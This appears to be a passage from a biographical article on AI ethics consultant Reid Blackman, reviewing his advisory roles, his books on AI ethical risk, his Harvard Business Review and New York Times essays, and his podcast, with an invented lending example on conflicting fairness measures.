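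The Government Blockchain Association's undated notice *New Organizational Changes at GBA* confirms Blackman's appointment as its new Ethics Officer, without the "Chief" that appears in his biographies. On 22 March 2020, the association's *New GBA Ethics Officer, Dr. Vasiliu-Feltes* (2020) had announced that Ingrid Vasiliu-Feltes, a healthcare executive with a background in bioethics, would lead its ethics program. Blackman's member profile on the association's site shows that he joined the association the next month, so he took over as Ethics Officer at some point between spring 2020 and August 2022.

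The notice doesn't describe his duties either. If he had the same job as his predecessor, he led the ethics program. He had some relevant experience, writing in the member profile that he had advised clients on the ethical development and use of blockchain. He listed medical records and financial instruments among the uses he knew about. His agency also offers him as an adviser on blockchain's particular dangers, such as bad governance and privacy violations. Blockchain can harm a patient whose diagnosis was wrong because nobody can quietly change the record, though the same feature is useful for a land registry.

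This is the only post the biographies call voluntary, which suggests that at least some of the others paid. It is unclear when it ended. New Books Network's *Ethical Machines*, a podcast page from 2024 or later, omits it but keeps the Canadian role in the present tense. Stern's 2025 profile still lists both, and NACD describes both as past. He may have stepped down years before anyone updated the longer biographies.

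### The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design initiative

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest technical professional organisation, with over 420,000 members. It writes many of the standards that let electronic devices work together. In 2015 it began a program on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The program's main product is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations. IEEE says the program aims for everyone involved in designing such systems to be "educated, trained, and empowered" to prioritise ethics.

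Blackman's two earliest biographies call him a member of this initiative. Membership could involve a lot of work or almost none. According to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, hundreds of experts wrote the first edition and the program had more than 3,000 members, while anyone could join its related groups on technical standards for free. Blackman is not listed as a member of the committee that wrote the business paper, which would have been the obvious place for an ethics consultant. The biographies are therefore the only evidence that he belonged, and they don't describe his contribution. No version from August 2022 onwards includes the membership, even as a past role, so he may have left or simply stopped mentioning it.

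The business paper is closer to Will Griffin than to Blackman on who should do ethics in a company. It quotes a call for more in-house ethicists but holds that the duty "belongs to everybody who works with it". It also notes that ethics graduates who understand how companies build technology are hard to find. Blackman could reply that this is a reason to train more.

### Talks to the FBI, NASA and the World Economic Forum

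At the top of its page, NACD calls Blackman "Advisor to AWS, US Bank, the FBI, NASA and the World Economic Forum". Amazon Web Services and US Bank were clients of Virtue. Below the headline, NACD says only that his work "includes advising and speaking to" the five organisations, which would be true if he had advised the two companies and given talks to the other three.

Accounts of Blackman's talks to the FBI, NASA and the World Economic Forum very probably grew into claims that he had advised them. In August 2022 AIhub wrote that he had "presented his work" to the FBI and the World Economic Forum, and Stern Strategy Group listed both among his audiences. Later lists also included NASA. His Thinkers50 biography, from about 2023, uses the phrase "advising and speaking to", while NACD's headline mentions only advising. His biography for Metaverse Safety Week again describes him as having delivered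 presentations to all three.

An adviser usually learns about an organisation's particular problems and answers questions about them over time. Nothing suggests that Blackman did this for the FBI or NASA, though both presumably hoped his talks on AI would contain advice. On his podcast, *Ethical Machines*, Blackman (2024) introduces himself as an "AI ethics advisor to government and business". It is easy to show that he advises business, but the evidence that he advises government comes mainly from Canada.

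## Books, articles and the Ethical Machines podcast

Blackman stopped writing for philosophy journals but has continued to publish for managers. Harvard Business Review Press published his first book, *Ethical Machines: Your Concise Guide to Totally Unbiased, Transparent, and Respectful AI*, in July 2022, according to Stern Strategy Group. The method it explains is roughly the one Virtue was selling at the time. His second book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* (2026), attacks much of that method.

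### The argument of *Ethical Machines*

Blackman starts with the scale of AI's ethical risks. A prejudiced loan officer can wrong only the applicants she handles, while a bank's software can wrong everyone who applies. In BRINK's *How to Implement AI Ethics in a Company*, an interview about the book, he said that companies love AI because it works fast and at scale, and that the ethical risks scale just as fast.

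He then identifies bias, a lack of explainability and violations of privacy as the three main risks that machine learning makes likely. Machine learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some patterns in data about people reflect discrimination, so the software may learn to discriminate. The patterns can also be too complex for anyone to follow, which makes the outputs hard to explain. And because training takes a huge amount of data, data scientists have an incentive to collect as much as they can, including information people would rather keep private.

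The risks in Blackman's first three categories aren't always the worst. He told BRINK that the main ethical risk of a self-driving car is killing and maiming pedestrians, and he puts such risks in a fourth category, for risks that depend on the system's purpose. By 2023 he was also advising companies not to make explainability a risk category of its own. In Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, he said that an ethics program should be able to cover blockchain and other new technologies, where explainability isn't relevant. Another reason to agree with him is that an unexplained output doesn't wrong anyone by itself. Few people mind not knowing why a music app chose a song, but a rejected loan applicant may have a right to know why.

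The next step is to make ethics concrete. Blackman thinks managers struggle with ethics because they see it as "squishy". He separates content (the ethical risks a company wants to avoid) from structure (the policies, processes and roles for avoiding them). Companies tend to build the structure before thinking enough about the content, and end up with an AI ethics statement too general to guide anyone. He told Pondering AI that even the Ku Klux Klan would sign a statement in favour of fairness.

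His remedy, as in Virtue's programs, is for companies to commit to specific actions. For example, a company that values privacy could promise never to sell customer data to a third party. If it had five values and made five commitments for each, it would have 25 commitments to put into practice.

No list of commitments covers everything, so a company also needs people who can judge hard cases. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, Blackman said the chief data officer or chief analytics officer should own the program, with help from risk managers, lawyers, cybersecurity staff and an ethicist. Data scientists don't have to resolve ethical problems, but they should learn to "smell the ethical smoke" and know whom to alert. Noticing a problem takes less skill than solving it, which partly answers the worry that engineers need ethical training before they can ask an ethicist for help, but some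 ethical problems look exactly like technical ones.

### Two ways to be fair

For example, no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, as with the bank's loan software described earlier. Blackman argues that choosing among these measures is an ethical decision, even if a data scientist makes it without noticing. He also discussed weighing them in AIhub's *AI ethics strategy* (2022).

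The following example is invented and is not Blackman's. A lender that serves people with poor credit gets 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay a loan and 20 would default, while in group B, 50 would repay and 50 would default. The lender's software rejects 80% of the future defaulters in each group, which is 16 people in group A and 40 in group B. It also rejects some applicants who would have repaid. The lender can choose between two versions of the software.

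| | Good applicants rejected | As a share of good applicants | As a share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, group A | 16 of 80 | 20% | 50% |
| Version 1, group B | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Version 2, group A | 4 of 80 | 5% | 20% |
| Version 2, group B | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% |

Version 1 gives good applicants the same chance whichever group they belong to. But half of its rejections in group A are mistakes, compared with a fifth in group B, so people in group A can complain that the software rejects them on much weaker grounds. Version 2 makes rejections equally reliable in both groups, but a good applicant from group B is four times as likely to be turned down as one from group A.

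More accurate software would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't remove the conflict. If the groups default at different rates and the software catches the same share of defaulters in each, it can satisfy both measures only by never rejecting a good applicant. Although the conflict is mathematical, Blackman told SAP that data scientists "can't math their way out of these problems".

The law may complicate the choice. In the SAP interview, Blackman described a bank that wants to approve mortgages more fairly but finds that it would have to consider race or gender, which anti-discrimination law forbids. The invented lender could face the same difficulty with version 2 if the only way to reduce mistakes in group A is to treat that group's applicants differently, so it needs a lawyer as well as an ethicist.

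### Can a firm agree on what is wrong?

Reviewers disagreed about how practical the book is. getAbstract, which summarises business books, called it "thoroughly applicable". Andrei Rogobete, who reviewed it for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, found it thought-provoking but expected some business readers to doubt that the approach was feasible. Blackman tells developers to concentrate on avoiding wrongs rather than applying a moral theory. Rogobete objected that people within a firm will probably disagree about what is wrong, so looking for wrongs may not clarify where the firm stands.

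Blackman's closest answer is in the Pondering AI interview, where he compared ethics to a jury trial. Jurors can disagree about whether the butler did it, and some can reasonably reach the wrong conclusion, but he still either did it or didn't. Their disagreement shows only that the truth is hard to find. This is a good reply to someone who thinks ethics is subjective, but it doesn't help much with Rogobete's objection, because a firm whose managers disagree still has to decide what to do, even if one of them is right.

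He gives a more useful reply in the same interview. Hobby Lobby, a craft chain with conservative Christian owners, and Patagonia, a clothing company known for its environmental activism, could both adopt an AI ethical risk program without agreeing on much else. Each would write its own commitments and set up a committee for cases those commitments don't settle. A committee's members might never agree on the two lending policies, but they could at least choose one deliberately and record their reasons.

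Rogobete also warned that anyone who wants a discussion of AI itself should look elsewhere. The warning is fair, but the omission isn't much of a defect in a book for managers. Blackman needs only enough about machine learning to explain where the main risks come from.

### Articles in the *Harvard Business Review*

Blackman lists 11 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, in *Publications*. The early ones are as much about ordinary workplace ethics as about AI. In 2020 he advised employers who monitor their staff to be open about it and to involve employees in choosing what to measure. Later that year he published a guide to building an AI ethics program, which recommended learning from medicine and using a company's existing committees.

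The next year he argued that companies that use AI need institutional review boards. In medicine and the social sciences, these boards review research on people before it starts and can block it. He was asking a lot of companies, since a board with that power could stop a profitable product.

Blackman returned to the subject in the magazine's July/August 2022 issue. *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee* begins with software from the health company Optum that many American health systems used to choose patients for follow-up care. A 2019 study found that only 18% of the patients the software picked were Black, when it should have been about 46%. The researchers estimated that the software had been used on at least 100 million patients.

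In an excerpt in The Living Library, Blackman recommends a committee of ethicists, lawyers, technologists, business strategists and "bias scouts". The Optum case supports having a mixed committee, but it's weaker evidence for including an ethicist. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and the health system had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Someone had to notice this, but seeing that it was unfair didn't require settling a difficult moral question, and a doctor or a statistician might have noticed it first.

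The article on explainability with Beena Ammanath followed that August. Blackman and Ammanath advised companies to explain an AI system when regulation requires it, when people need an explanation to use the system properly, or when an explanation could help improve the system or show whether it is fair. Companies therefore don't need to explain every system, and demanding an explanation can mean giving up a more accurate system for a simpler one. That would be a bad trade for a system that picks songs, but it could be a good one for a lender, whose applicants may want to know what to change before they apply again.

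Other articles from 2022 covered AI ethics training for all staff, the ethics of blockchain, and "citizen data scientists", employees without specialist training who build models with easy-to-use tools. In 2023, the magazine published "How to Avoid the Ethical Nightmares of Emerging Technology" in its Big Ideas series. Blackman had told Pondering AI about the article beforehand. He thought companies were afraid of the word "ethics", and that the phrase "ethical nightmares" would make the word easier for them to say. He also wanted them to look beyond AI to technologies such as quantum computing. "Ethical nightmares" became the basis of his second book.

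### Two essays in the *New York Times*

Blackman's most controversial article was about the messaging app Signal rather than AI. The *New York Times* published the essay, *The Signal App and the Danger of Privacy at All Costs*, in December 2022. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The essay began with Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, who had promised Signal $1 million a year. Blackman objected to the fashionable idea behind the gift, that technology free of corporate and government control is best for society.

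The response was hostile. The Washington Examiner's *Privacy and its discontents* (2023) said Blackman's piece could not have been more wrong. In *NYT Worries Big Brother Is Not Watching You*, Benz (2023) found it absurd that Blackman applied the term "technology overlords" to engineers at an open-source messaging app rather than to people like Mark Zuckerberg or Jeff Bezos.

Blackman defended the essay to Pondering AI by attacking fanaticism, which he understands as letting one value trump all others whatever the circumstances. If looking through a window at someone getting changed would stop a genocide, one should look and apologise afterwards. This shows that privacy isn't absolute, but encryption differs from a window because if Signal could read one suspected murderer's messages, it could read everybody's, and so could a government or a thief who got the same means. Someone who weighs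 this up could agree that lives matter more than privacy and still conclude, without being a fanatic, that nobody should have that power.

His other *Times* essay, in February 2023, criticized Microsoft for rushing out its AI chatbot to compete with Google. He told Pondering AI that companies can't be relied on to regulate themselves, because each wants to release its product first and may skip ethical risk due diligence. He wanted governments to forbid the nightmares, with severe penalties, and to let companies differ on questions where reasonable people disagree.

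### *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*

Blackman's second book went on sale on 21 April 2026. The German bookseller preigu lists Virtue as the publisher, so he seems to have published it through his own company. All Tech Is Human's *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge Book Release* gives the subtitle as "How to avoid the worst of AI".

Blackman argues that companies are managing newer kinds of AI with rules they wrote for narrow AI, which does one job, such as scoring loan applications. He compares this to looking after a tiger with a guidebook for cats. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, can go wrong in many more ways, and AI agents add further risks because they take actions, often together with other agents. The book's description mentions an "ethical flash crash", presumably a disaster in which automated decisions trigger one another before anyone can step in, as in a sudden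 stock market crash.

With the new method, a company identifies its AI ethical nightmares, then decides what resources it will build to avoid them and how it will train people to use those resources. Teams describe each nightmare concretely and score it by likelihood and severity so they can start with the ones that matter most. The method has seven steps and applies to a whole company, a department or a single project.

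Suppose the bank replaces its loan software with an agent that talks to applicants and makes them offers. One nightmare is that it promises thousands of people terms the bank can't honour in one night. The team could limit how many offers the agent may make before an employee checks them, and train that employee to notice bad offers rather than approve every one. Doing this is much quicker than writing a policy on the responsible use of agents, and probably more useful.

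The method keeps the first book's emphasis on avoiding harm and being specific, but changes the starting point. In 2023 Blackman was still telling companies to write an ethics statement, compare it with their current practice, and then build a program. *Unscripted with Reid Blackman* (2026), from Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz, describes him as discarding the "values-first playbook", on the grounds that top-down policies take a year or more to pass and are out of date by then. He also now wants front-line teams to do much of the work, because a risk board can't keep up with it. In 2022 he had recommended such a committee, and had written that no program could work without leadership and ownership from the top.

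Blackman had shown signs of the change earlier, in the Pondering AI interview, when he wanted an ethics statement to specify nightmares rather than lofty goals. Nightmares are a better answer to Rogobete than anything in the first book, because managers who disagree about fairness can probably agree that they don't want to cheat thousands of customers in one night.

Focusing on nightmares is less helpful with undramatic wrongs. Neither version of the invented lender's software is obviously a nightmare, but one of them may still be unfair to a lot of people. A team could decide that unequal rejection rates are a nightmare too, but it would need some view about fairness to do so, which is where the values-first approach started. In 2023, Blackman advised dealing with the nightmares first and the merely "pretty bad" things in a later phase, which is sensible as long as the company gets to that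 phase.

### The podcast

Blackman also interviews people on *Ethical Machines*, a podcast named after his first book. Apple Podcasts lists 82 episodes and gives 2024 as the starting year. Some material may be older, because in November 2025 he ran a conversation with the philosopher David Danks that he said was almost three years old. During a season, new episodes come out most weeks, usually with one guest and lasting between 40 minutes and an hour. He also repeats old episodes, and in spring 2026 he used several episodes to play the audiobook of *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*.

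Most guests are academics, especially philosophers. Luciano Floridi, who had served with Blackman on EY's board, argued in a February 2026 episode that not every student needs to learn to write well. LSE's *Don’t Believe the Hype About AI Job Displacement* (2026) advertised an episode with LSE philosopher Kate Vredenburgh and a virtual reality specialist. Others, such as a lawyer at the insurer Progressive, manage AI risk for a living.

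Blackman's own opinions appear in the episode notes. In April 2026 he discussed ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified to. He called himself "a bit of a skeptic" and asked whether it prevents harm and whether a generic standard can keep up with AI. His guest, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, defended it, and Blackman thought he made a strong case. The scepticism fits the second book, since a company could pass an audit of its procedures without considering its own worst outcomes.

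A month later he talked to the Thomson Reuters Foundation about its survey of how companies govern AI, which found that 85% of companies gave their employees no training on AI risks. Blackman called this "just insane". He sells such training, but the figure is worrying regardless.

He is less worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In February 2026 he wrote that he tends to dismiss such claims when introducing his guest Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Sweden. Häggström argued that AI will become more intelligent than people and then dominate them much as they dominate other species, unless people change how they develop it. In May 2025 Blackman had interviewed Risto Uuk and Torben Swoboda, who examined three popular arguments for ignoring existential risk and found them all flawed.

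Ignoring the end of humanity makes some sense for a consultant, because a bank trying to avoid its own nightmares can't do much to prevent that one. It makes less sense for someone who wants governments to regulate the nightmares of AI. His own method implies that governments should score each nightmare by likelihood and severity, and an outcome this severe could deserve attention even if it were quite unlikely.
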